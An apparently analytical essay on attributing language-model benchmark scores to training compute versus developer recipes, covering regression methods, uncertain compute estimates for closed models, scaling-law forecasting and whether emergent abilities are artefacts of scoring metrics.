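Fine-tuning dozens of models is expensive, and the developers of closed models do not release the weights it requires. Researchers can instead correct for developer and date statistically. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson did this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), using scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering.

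They fitted the regression

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

where y is the score, adjusted so that guessing counts as zero. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which spreads out values near 0 and 1 so that a straight line fits better. There is one δ for each of three release periods, and it stands for progress shared by all developers. There is one ν for each of ten main developers, from OpenAI and Google to Alibaba's Qwen team, and for groups of smaller ones. Mertens and colleagues call this developer effect the "secret sauce". Whatever is left over for an individual model goes into ε.

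The estimate of β is 0.79, which means that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Any other effect can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute by asking how much extra compute would have raised the score as far:

M = 10^(effect / β)

For example, δ for the last period is 0.69, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5, so a developer in 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times the compute to match the score of a similar model from late 2024. The main results are easier to judge as score changes, which the last column gives for a model that starts at 30%.

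| Difference between models | Log-odds | Equivalent compute | A score of 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute | 0.79 | 10× | 49% |
| Last release period, compared with the first | 0.69 | 7.5× | 46% |
| DeepSeek, compared with small developers | 0.28 | 2.3× | 36% |
| Nvidia, compared with small developers | 1.41 | 61× | 64% |
| 90th-percentile model, compared with the 10th, same developer and period | 1.27 | 41× | 60% |

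The 61-fold difference in compute corresponds to a difference between scores of 30% and 64%. Compute factors are large partly because scores rise slowly with compute. The 61-fold figure also compares Nvidia with small developers, while the gap between Nvidia and DeepSeek is about 27-fold. Some of Nvidia's advantage may come from how its compute was counted. Its Minitron 4B, the most efficient main-developer model at a score of 15%, is a pruned and distilled version of a larger Nvidia model. Mertens and colleagues list its training compute as 10^21.4 FLOP, which for 4 billion parameters implies only about 100 billion tokens, so the figure evidently omits the larger model's training.

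The developer effects are very uncertain for companies at the frontier. OpenAI's estimated effect is 0.81, with a standard error of 0.69. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one-fifth to about 550 times a small developer's efficiency.

The spread between models of one developer is easier to explain. Most of the 809 models come from a public leaderboard, where 770 entries descend from 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues usually give a fine-tuned model the token count of its base model, so several entries can have identical compute but quite different post-training. Post-training could explain much of the 41-fold spread, along with specialization and errors in the token counts.

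Mertens and colleagues divided up the variation in scores using a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation, the developer 14% and release period about 7%. The remaining 47% was specific to individual models. Among 122 models from the main developers, compute explained 45%. The developer's share ranged from 14% to 34% depending on the sample.

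This regression is meant to control for release period, but δ cannot show what kind of progress it measures. Almost all of the gain came between the first period and the second, which began in October 2023, and none came between the second and the third. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues dated the spread of training on the test task to close to October 2023. Since MMLU-Pro is also multiple choice, some of the 7.5-fold gain in "efficiency" may be practice at multiple choice. The estimated gain also varies widely with model size. Applying the conversion formula to the published coefficients for the main developers gives a 1.7-fold gain for their 61 smaller models, which is not distinguishable from no gain, and a 51-fold gain for their 61 larger ones.

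### Is the frontier 80–90% compute?

Mertens and colleagues claim that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. This is consistent with the 32% figure, which describes differences among all kinds of models. For the frontier, they took the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, GPT-4.5, and estimated how much of each score came from compute. The share was 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5.

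These percentages are shares of a level, so they depend on the starting point used for compute. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if compute is counted from 10¹⁸ FLOP, but counting from 10²¹ FLOP gives 62% and 84%. The change between the two models is a better guide because it doesn't depend on a starting point. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues attribute 2.9 to compute, 0.7 to shared progress and 0.3 to the developer, and subtract 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its compute.

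The 2.9 is the slope, 0.79, multiplied by the difference in log compute, 3.7. Both numbers are open to question. Using one slope for every model means assuming that ten times the compute helps Google as much as it helps a small developer, and helps as much at 10²⁶ FLOP as at 10²². Mertens and colleagues found no significant change in the slope over time, but had too few models to check whether it differed between developers. It does seem to differ by scale, since among the main developers it is 1.10 for models below the median compute and 0.47 for those above. With a slope of 0.47, compute contributes 1.7 of the 2.5, or about two-thirds. The lower slope could be partly an artifact, because errors in the compute figures flatten a slope and are probably largest for big closed models.

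The estimates also depend on the benchmark. MMLU-Pro mostly tests academic knowledge, which a model can plausibly keep acquiring with more parameters and more text. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, Mertens and colleagues estimate a shared efficiency gain of 11-fold, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro, and a spread between models of one developer of 186-fold, compared with 41-fold. Because the figures differ this much between knowledge and mathematics, there is little reason to assume the 80–90% figure holds for false-belief stories or strategic games.

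### Compute figures for closed models

The difference of 3.7 in log compute assumes that GPT-4.5 was trained with 10^27.6 FLOP. OpenAI has not published the model's training compute. Mertens and colleagues took this estimate and those for 15 other models from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and they acknowledge that the estimates are very uncertain.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how its researchers estimate training compute when a developer does not state it. They prefer to calculate it from the number of parameters and training tokens. If they can't, they use the chips and running time, assuming that large runs reach 30–50% of peak speed. If neither method is possible, they fit a curve of benchmark score against compute for models whose compute is known, then read off the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score.

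Training compute estimates based on benchmark scores can't be used to study how compute affects those scores, and Epoch AI warns against doing so. Suppose a developer is ten times as efficient as its rivals and uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a score that normally takes 3 × 10²⁵. The method will assign the model 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model will match the usual relationship between compute and score by construction, hiding the developer's advantage. Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute and found it wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, an unusually efficient model that took 1.0 × 10²⁴.

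Epoch AI labels each record in its database by how uncertain it is. A "confident" compute figure should be within a factor of 3 of the true value in either direction, a "likely" one within 10, and a "speculative" one within about 30. With Mertens and colleagues' slope, a 30-fold error in compute moves a predicted score of 50% down to 24% or up to 76%. With only a speculative figure, researchers can therefore put almost no limit on how much of a model's score came from something other than compute.

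Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute can differ widely. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives 6.4 × 10²⁵, which was inferred from benchmark scores and is about one-sixtieth of the figure Mertens and colleagues used. In separate work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and about half that in 16-bit arithmetic. The table gives the compute these figures imply and how much of the 2.5 rise in log-odds it would explain with the slope of 0.79.

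| Basis for GPT-4.5's compute | FLOP | Rise explained by compute (of 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| LifeArchitect.ai, used by Mertens and colleagues | 4.0 × 10²⁷ | 2.9 |
| Chips and days, high end (8-bit, 50% of peak) | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 |
| Chips and days, low end (16-bit, 30% of peak) | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 |
| Benchmark scores, Epoch AI | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 |

The top figure is almost certainly too high, because even 100,000 H100s running at full 8-bit speed for 165 days would perform only 2.8 × 10²⁷ operations. The bottom figure is probably too low, since Epoch AI believes that GPT-4.5 took more compute than GPT-5, which it puts at 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Within these limits, compute accounts for between about 60% and all of the rise. If the slope at this scale is also 0.47, the 60% falls to about a third.

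Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai figures and still found compute to be the largest factor. The best remaining model was DeepSeek V3, which scored 73.2%, and they attribute 1.5 of its improvement over Llama 2 to compute. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. They enter its compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches the 6ND formula applied to all 671 billion parameters and DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the 37 billion instead gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, which fits the model's absence from Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵. Compute then explains only about 0.5 of the improvement, which is 1.8 when calculated from the two scores. (The published table gives 2.5, the same as for GPT-4.5, which looks like a copying error.) The 0.5 is provisional, because correcting every mixture-of-experts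 model in the data would also change the slope, but this check does not support the 80–90% figure.

Even less information is public about the leading models of 2026. In its table of models, Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 "speculative" and gives none for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. In September 2026 the largest known training run in the table was still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. PC Gamer reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips, but an estimate also requires the chips' speed and the length of the run. At H100 speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, 100,000 chips would deliver between 1.5 × 10²⁶ and 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month. Newer chips are several times faster, and the length of the run could easily change the total by another factor of five.

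## Estimating the effect of compute from many families at once

Developers of open models usually publish parameter and token counts, so a researcher can put hundreds of models with known compute on one chart. Fitting a single line through all of them can misestimate the effect of compute, though it is appealing because most families have only a few sizes. An invented example with three developers shows the problem. Compute is on a logarithmic scale, so each step of one is a tenfold increase.

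| Family | log₁₀ of compute | Scores | Mean log compute | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 21, 22 | 40, 42, 44 | 21 | 42 |
| B | 22, 23, 24 | 54, 56, 58 | 23 | 56 |
| C | 24, 25, 26 | 68, 70, 72 | 25 | 70 |

### Three slopes from nine models

Inside every family, the score rises by 2 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The family means rise by 14 points for every two steps, or 7 points per tenfold increase. The pooled slope, which ignores families, comes from the usual least-squares formula

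b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x is log compute, y is the score, and x̄ = 23 and ȳ = 56 are the means of all nine models. The products in the numerator add up to 180 and the squares in the denominator to 30, so b = 6.

Of those 30 units of variation in compute, 6 come from differences within families and 24 from differences between family means. The pooled slope is the average of the other two slopes, weighted by these amounts, which is (6 × 2 + 24 × 7) / 30 = 6. The weights depend on which models the developers happened to release. If each family spanned four steps instead of two, with the same slopes and means, both weights would be 24 and the pooled slope would drop to 4.5, even though the effect of compute would be the same.

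The within-family slope of 2 comes closest to the causal effect of compute, because it compares models that share most of their recipe. The slope of 7 measures how much better a family does when its developer used ten times the compute and also did whatever else such developers do. The slope of 6 is useful for predicting a model's score from its compute alone, provided the model comes from a similar mix of families.

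From family A to family C, mean compute rises by four steps and scores rise by 28 points. At 2 points a step, compute produces 8 of those points, and the recipe produces the other 20. The pooled line still accounts for 90% of the variance in scores, so a researcher could truthfully report that compute "explains" that much of it.

### One regression for both slopes

A regression can estimate the two slopes separately if it splits each model's log compute into its family's mean and its deviation from that mean:

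yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β_W (xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ) + β_B x̄ᵢ + uᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here i is the family and j is the model. β_W is the within-family slope and β_B is the between-family slope, which are 2 and 7 in the example. The family effect uᵢ is how far a whole family is above or below the line through the family means, and ε is the remaining deviation of a single model.

Statisticians call uᵢ a random intercept. They assume that the family effects come from a normal distribution centered on zero and estimate its spread. Giving each family its own fixed constant would also yield the right β_W, but those constants would fit the family means exactly and leave no differences between families from which to estimate β_B.

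A random intercept does not help if the regression has only one slope for compute. This model assumes that family effects are unrelated to compute, which is false whenever the developers with the most compute also have the best recipes. It gives less weight to the differences between families but does not remove them. If the variance of the family effects is three times that of ε, the between-family weight in the example falls from 24 to 2.4, and the slope becomes (6 × 2 + 2.4 × 7) / 8.4 = 3.4, which is not the answer to any of the three questions.

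The effect of compute may also differ between families. A random slope vᵢ allows for this by giving family i the slope β_W + vᵢ. A slope estimated from three sizes is very noisy, so the regression pulls each family's slope toward the average. Suppose the true slopes have a standard deviation of 1, and scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between training runs. A slope estimated from three sizes one step apart then has an error variance of 2² / 2 = 2. The true slopes have a variance of 1, so the family's own estimate gets a weight of 1 / (1 + 2) = 1/3. If the average slope is 2, a measured slope of 5 becomes 2 + (5 − 2) / 3 = 3.

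Real slopes vary a great deal, and much of the variation depends on the scale of the score. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) lists compute and test scores for 77 base models from 21 families. The next table shows the rise in score per tenfold increase in compute on MMLU and on HellaSwag, the test of common sense, calculated from the smallest and largest models in each of four families. OPT is an older family from Meta.

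| Family | Models compared | MMLU, points | HellaSwag, points | HellaSwag, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M and 12B | 0.2 | 19 | 0.83 |
| OPT | 125M and 66B | 0.4 | 16 | 0.71 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.5B and 72B | 17 | 16 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 | 7B and 70B | 26 | 10 | 0.68 |

On MMLU, Pythia and OPT barely improve because all their models score close to chance. On HellaSwag, Llama 2 has the lowest slope in percentage points because even its smallest model scores 78%, which leaves little room to improve. In log-odds, the four HellaSwag slopes are similar. But correcting for guessing before converting to log-odds, as Mertens and colleagues did for MMLU-Pro, raises Pythia's slope to 1.8 and leaves Llama 2's at 0.7, because the smallest Pythia model is only two points above chance. Whether compute has the same effect in every family therefore depends on the scale used.

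Changing the scale does not correct a within-family slope that is already wrong. Suppose all three invented developers distill their smallest model from a larger one, which adds 2 points to its score. The within-family slope falls from 2 to 1, while the slope between family means stays at 7 and the pooled slope falls only to 5.8. The within-family slope was the closest of the three to the causal effect, and distillation distorts it far more than the others. Random slopes would not reveal the problem, since the slope is too low by the same amount in every family.

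### Errors in compute

Random errors in the compute figures also make slopes too flat. They spread the points sideways without changing any score, so the same rise in scores extends over a wider range of apparent compute. If V is the variance of true log compute and Vₑ the variance of the error, the estimated slope is about

b × V / (V + Vₑ)

An error with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log₁₀ means a typical compute figure is off by a factor of three. In the invented data, such errors would reduce the pooled slope from 6 to about 5.6 and the within-family slope from 2 to about 1.6. With typical errors of a factor of ten, the slopes would fall to about 4.7 and 1. The within-family slope shrinks by a larger proportion because models in one family span a narrower range of compute.

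That calculation assumes a separate error for each model. If a developer's token count is wrong by the same factor for every size, the whole family shifts along the log-compute axis and the within-family slope is unaffected. This is a practical advantage of sweeps within families of open models, whose parameter counts are known almost exactly.

Some errors are systematic. Microsoft's Phi-1.5 scored 43.9% on MMLU with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, while Llama 2 7B scored 43.8% with 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, about 72 times as much. Ruan and colleagues think the likely reason is that the 6ND figure omits the compute used to generate Phi's training text. But on XWinograd, a multilingual test of what pronouns refer to, Phi-1.5 scored 51%, close to chance, and Llama 2 7B scored 75%. Missing compute would not favor one test over another, so the choice of training text must matter too.

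### Models that are relatives

A regression normally treats each model as a separate piece of evidence, but two fine-tuned versions of one base model share their pretraining and usually score alike. If a data set has n models in groups of m relatives, and the correlation between relatives is ρ, it holds about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. The leaderboard that Mertens and colleagues used has 770 entries descended from 211 base models, so m is about 3.6. With an invented but plausible correlation of 0.8, those entries are worth about 250 independent ones. Ordinary standard errors would be too small by a factor of nearly 1.8.

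The between-family slope, β_B, depends on even less evidence. Nine models from three families provide only three family means, and testing more fine-tuned versions of those models doesn't increase that number. Error bars for β_B should come from resampling whole families, and a fair test of a forecast should hold out whole families too.

### Observational scaling laws

Two models trained with equal compute can rank in opposite orders on different tests. Qwen1.5-0.5B and OPT-6.7B both took 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, but the Qwen model scored 39% on MMLU and 49% on HellaSwag, while the OPT model scored 25% and 69%. A single family effect cannot describe both gaps, so Ruan and colleagues give each family a separate efficiency for each of several kinds of ability, which they extract from the scores.

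The analysis starts with a table of 77 base models and their scores on eight standard tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag, mathematics problems and programming tasks. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. The first is roughly a general average, the second emphasizes mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming. A model's values on these three components, written together as S, can therefore replace its eight scores.

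Next they relate these numbers to compute in each family f:

S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

The slope θ_f and the starting level ν_f describe how efficiently a family turns compute into each capability. In families with a consistent recipe, log compute accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the first component. Families with few model sizes can exceed 90% by chance, as three unrelated points do about one time in five. The efficiency terms also don't explain why families differ. A family can have a high ν_f because of better text, training on the test task, or contamination, which the method does not try to detect.

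The last step connects the capabilities to a new target test, with one set of constants for all families:

ln(Y / (1 − Y)) = β·S + α

Here Y is accuracy on the target and β·S is a weighted sum of the three components. One can then convert the right-hand side into the compute that Llama 2, the reference family, would need to do equally well. If a model trained with 10²² FLOP does as well as Llama 2 would at 10²³, it is ten times as efficient as Llama 2 on that target.

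To test the method, Ruan and colleagues usually fitted it to 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. The targets included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. For the arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter and dropped the mathematics problems from the inputs, because the prediction would otherwise have been too easy. The three components predicted the stronger models' scores much more accurately than training compute did. In May 2024 they published their fitted formulas before new models came out. The formulas accurately predicted the scores of later models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which is larger than any model in the original data.

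### Forecasting a larger model from a small one

Ruan and colleagues need a model's scores on standard tests before they can predict its score on another, so the model must already exist. A developer deciding whether to pay for a larger model needs a forecast before training. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, offer one, based on 30 families and 12 tests. They also assume that a few underlying skills produce all the scores. For skill k in family i, their formula is

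θᵢₖ = αᵢₖ + βₖ₁ log N + βₖ₂ log D + βₖ₃ (log N × log D)

with N parameters and D training tokens. Each family has its own starting level α, but all families share the slopes β. One small model is enough to estimate α, and the shared slopes then carry the forecast to larger sizes. Working with three skills also saves parameters. With 30 families, the basic version has 159 numbers to estimate, compared with 396 for a regression on compute that gives every family a separate level on every test.

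Sharing slopes is a strong assumption, but evidence on loss suggests that it works for some families. Choshen and colleagues estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws and found that the constants differed sharply between families. They took the two constants for model size from an earlier study and fitted only the others to each new family. For OLMo, this method used checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model to predict the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1%. For OPT's 175-billion-parameter model, the error was 37% when they started from 8.7 billion parameters and 15% when they started from 30 billion. For comparison, assuming that the target model would do no better than the best smaller model gave an average error of 18% across families.

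Maia Polo and colleagues tested *Sloth* on one family at a time, including only that family's smallest model in the training data and predicting the performance of its other models. When they tested a family's base models, they removed the chat versions from the training data, and they did not test an old version of a family when a newer one was in the training data. *Sloth*'s average error was no higher than that of a version that modeled each benchmark separately, and it was often lower than that of regressions on compute alone. On some benchmarks, a version with no family-specific levels did about as well as a more complete one, so the family effects there may be small.

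Because the formula separates parameters from tokens, it can also describe how each affects a skill. Reasoning (mathematics, logic puzzles and hard science questions) depended mostly on parameters, while knowledge depended on both. For a budget of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, the formula's optimum is 31 billion parameters and 0.18 trillion tokens for reasoning, but 370 million parameters and 15 trillion tokens for knowledge. It would be unwise to train a model with these allocations. Both token counts are at the edge of the range that Maia Polo and colleagues allowed, and without those limits the optimum would have been even fewer tokens for reasoning and even more for knowledge.

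The estimate for tokens is weak because in many families every model size was trained on the same number of tokens, so much of the evidence comes from comparing families. Maia Polo and colleagues justify the interaction term by noting that scores rise steeply with size in Qwen2, which had many training tokens, and hardly at all in Pythia, which had few. Those two families also differ in the quality of their training text and in how much it resembled the tests. A separate α for each family removes differences in level but not in slope, so the interaction term can still include the effects of other differences between families.

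### The highest score a compute budget allows

For planning or regulation, the typical score at a given amount of compute may matter less than the score a skilled developer could get from a base model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate this upper limit, which they call a capability boundary, in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. The boundary is the score that 98% of post-trained models with a given pretraining compute do not exceed. They chose 98% over the maximum because every family has outliers.

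Their method is quantile regression. Ordinary regression penalizes errors equally in both directions and finds the average. Quantile regression for the 98th percentile charges 0.98 for each point by which a score is above the curve and 0.02 for each point by which it is below, a ratio of 49 to 1, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models are above it. The curve is an S-shape in log compute z:

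q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

where y₀ is the floor, L the height of the rise, a its position, and b, which cannot be negative, its steepness.

Zhang and colleagues used about 5,000 existing results and tested some 2,400 more models. They fitted a boundary curve intended to have 98% of models below it. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary is 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on the hardest problems in the mathematics set MATH, and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. To see whether the boundary holds over time, they divided the leaderboard models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the curve in one period and checked it in the next. The share of new models below the curve differed from 98% by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

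On four of the six tests, the error stayed within 2 points from one period to the next. Zhang and colleagues overstate this result when they call it nearly deterministic. The curve is meant to have 98% of models below it, so even an absurdly high curve would be only 2 points off. The penalty used for fitting is a stricter measure because it also increases when the curve is too high. On new models, it was 21% lower for the S-curve than for the flat line, so knowing the compute clearly helps, but a good part of the penalty remains. Many of the models also share a base model, so the top 2% at a given compute may reflect only a handful of pretraining runs.

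The boundary moved on the MATH problems. In a separate analysis by model size and date, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the attainable score for 13-billion-parameter models rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data. On MMLU-Pro it rose only from 15% to 52%. This comparison holds size constant but not compute, because newer models of a given size have often trained on far more text. The original 13-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 1 trillion tokens, and Qwen3's smaller models trained on 36 trillion. The gains therefore reflect both extra compute and better recipes.

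Like Ruan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues reduced their six scores to components. The first three accounted for about 95% of the variation, but only the first rose clearly with compute. Ruan and colleagues had found that, within each family, the lower components generally rose with compute too. Both results can hold if differences between families hide the trend when all the models are pooled. In that case, compute may predict a model's score poorly on an ability that depends heavily on the second or third component, unless the model's family is also known.

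### Forecasting a score without explaining it

In their most impressive forecast, Ruan and colleagues used results from weaker models to predict GPT-4's scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model acts over many steps. The inputs were GPT-4's scores on standard tests, with a heavy weight on programming, and did not include its training compute. The forecast was accurate, which is good evidence that agent scores are correlated with scores on simpler tests. It doesn't show whether GPT-4 did well on the simpler tests because of compute, training text or post-training.

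The slope that forecasts best may be the wrong one for a causal claim, so attribution requires different evidence from forecasting. Suppose a fourth developer in the invented data releases a family with a mean log compute of 27. If recipes keep improving along with compute, the between-family slope correctly forecasts a mean score of 84. If the developer of family C instead spends 100 times as much compute on its old recipe, its mean score rises only from 70 to 74. Someone who had used the slope of 7 to forecast several new families correctly would expect 84 here too, which is 10 points too high.

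Zhang and colleagues state that their boundaries do not imply that compute is the only cause. The same caution applies to *Sloth*, even though it uses within-family differences. If developers routinely distill their small models, the shared slopes will understate the effect of compute. They will still forecast the next family better than the true slopes would, because its developer will probably distill its small models too. Testing on held-out families cannot reveal a bias that also affects those families, including in a regression on scores from false-belief stories.

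## Whether sudden gains are produced by pass/fail scoring

Forecasts like these need scores that rise regularly with compute, but on some tests every small model scores near chance and then a larger one does well. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They infer that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. They describe the typical chart as flat up to a critical scale and well above chance beyond it.

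The definition combines three claims:

- Absence: below some scale, models have none of the ability.
- Sharpness: once scores begin to rise, they rise steeply over a small increase in scale.
- Unpredictability: results from smaller models do not reveal when the rise will come, or whether it will.

Each claim can be true without the others. A score that starts at chance level and later rises slowly shows absence without sharpness, and a jump that researchers correctly forecast is sharp but predictable. Absence also does not imply unpredictability, because models that all score zero may still be improving in a way that another measure would detect.

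Wei and colleagues' best evidence that new abilities are unpredictable comes from Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and its developers suspected that its architecture was the cause and suggested trying another kind. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without any such change, so people who knew the smaller models well had guessed wrong. The scale at which an ability appears also varies between model families. On 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA and GPT-3 models that were larger and used more compute did not.

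### How steady gains can look like a jump

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring was part of the explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer improved even among models whose scores stayed near chance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion into an argument with testable predictions. It has three premises:

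1. As the models in a family grow, the probability p that they produce each correct token rises smoothly.
2. The answer is k tokens long, and the metric gives credit only if all k are right.
3. Errors on different tokens are independent.

The score is then about p^k. With k = 10, it behaves as follows.

| p | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 | Score, p¹⁰ | Chance of no right answer in 100 questions |
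|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.0 | 0.6% | 55% |
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 10.7% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 34.9% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9% | Under 0.01% |

Raising p from 0.60 to 0.80 adds 10 points to the score, and raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 49. The first increase is larger in relative terms, since it multiplies the score by 18 while the second multiplies it by less than 6. But the first is hard to see on a chart with a linear vertical axis, because the score reaches only 11%.

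To relate p to model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume for illustration that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N. In slightly changed notation,

p = exp(−(c/N)^a), so score ≈ exp(−k(c/N)^a)

where c and a are positive constants. A larger k does not make this curve any steeper on the usual logarithmic axis. It moves the whole curve to the right. If a is 0.5, the score needs about 81 times as many parameters to rise from 1% to 60%, whatever the length of the answer. Going from one token to ten means that the rise happens in models 100 times larger. All-or-nothing scoring therefore accounts for the long flat stretch more readily than for the steepness.

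Gaps between model sizes can also make gains look sudden. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI offered GPT-3 models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest was 26 times the size of the next largest. With a = 0.5, the formula allows a score to rise from 5% to 56% between those two models, which would appear on a chart as one steep line. Schaeffer and colleagues list testing too few large models as a cause of apparent emergence, along with the choice of metric and small test sets.

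They concede that the third premise, that errors are independent, is false. One carrying error can make several digits wrong. When errors cluster, more answers are entirely right than p^k implies. With p = 0.9 and k = 10, the score is 35% if errors are independent and 90% if they always occur together. The formula is best taken as a rough illustration of how a jump could arise.

### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and image networks

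Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on GPT-3 models, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples. When answers had four or five digits and were scored by accuracy, the ability seemed to emerge suddenly as model size increased. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. On this measure, the models improved steadily with size. As the formula predicts, accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to it.

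They also enlarged the test sets. A 100-question test can't produce a score between 0 and 1%. A model that is right 0.6% of the time will more often than not get none right on such a test, as the last column of the table shows. With about 500 questions, it would have a 95% chance of getting at least one right. With enough questions, every GPT-3 model did better than chance on both tasks, even when measured by accuracy, so it was wrong to claim that some of the models lacked these abilities.

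Small gains are even harder to detect on multiple-choice tests, because chance is well above zero. Guessing among four options gives an expected score of 25%. Distinguishing a true score of 27% from that takes about 1,900 questions, if the difference has to be two standard errors. On a test with a few dozen items, both models would appear to be at chance.

The claim that the improvement was predictable has less support. Four model sizes are too few to show much about the shape of a curve, and describing existing models is easier than forecasting a new one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, rejects the claim that emergence "evaporates" in these charts. Edit distance may also measure a different skill. A model can earn partial credit by multiplying only the last digits of the two numbers, which gives the last digit of the product, even if it can't multiply two-digit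 numbers.

For other families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published BIG-Bench results. They screened these with an existing emergence score, which divides the range of a family's scores by the typical change from one model size to the next:

E = ± (max yᵢ − min yᵢ) / √median((yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

where yᵢ is the score of the i-th model in order of size, and the sign is positive if the best score comes from a larger model than the worst. At most 5 of 39 metrics showed possible emergence. According to the survey, they required a score above 100, which it calls notably stringent. It is: a family with scores of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 50% gets exactly 100 and would not count.

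A list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei compiled by hand avoids this problem. More than 92% of the cases on it appeared under two metrics: exact string match, which requires the whole answer to be right, and multiple-choice grade, which gives credit only if the model rates the right option highest. This is weaker evidence if those two metrics are common in BIG-Bench, since a metric that most tasks use will also account for most of the jumps.

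Wei and colleagues had pointed out that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single choice, so p^k does not apply. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the metric used there, multiple-choice grade, is discontinuous, because credit goes from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes slightly more probable than its closest rival. They took tasks on which LaMDA seemed to show emergence and rescored them with the Brier score, the squared difference between a model's probabilities and the truth, and the jumps disappeared.

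Researchers have also produced sudden jumps deliberately through their choice of metric. The average error of small networks that compress and reconstruct images fell smoothly, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. The experiment shows that a metric can create the appearance of emergence in a system that improves gradually, but it doesn't establish how often this has happened with language models.

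In the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some earlier claims appear to be mirages. Schaeffer went further in comments to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The evidence supports the paper's more cautious claim.

### Why multiple choice stays hard to predict

A year later, Schaeffer worked with a larger group on why scores on multiple-choice tests remain hard to forecast even though pretraining loss is so regular. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation of a score from start to finish. A model first assigns the right answer a probability among everything it could write next. The evaluator then divides this by the total probability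 of the listed options:

share of right option = P(right) / (P(right) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …)

The score depends on whether this share is larger than the share of each wrong option. If the right option has 40%, the model is marked correct when three wrong options have 20% each, but incorrect when one wrong option has the remaining 60%.

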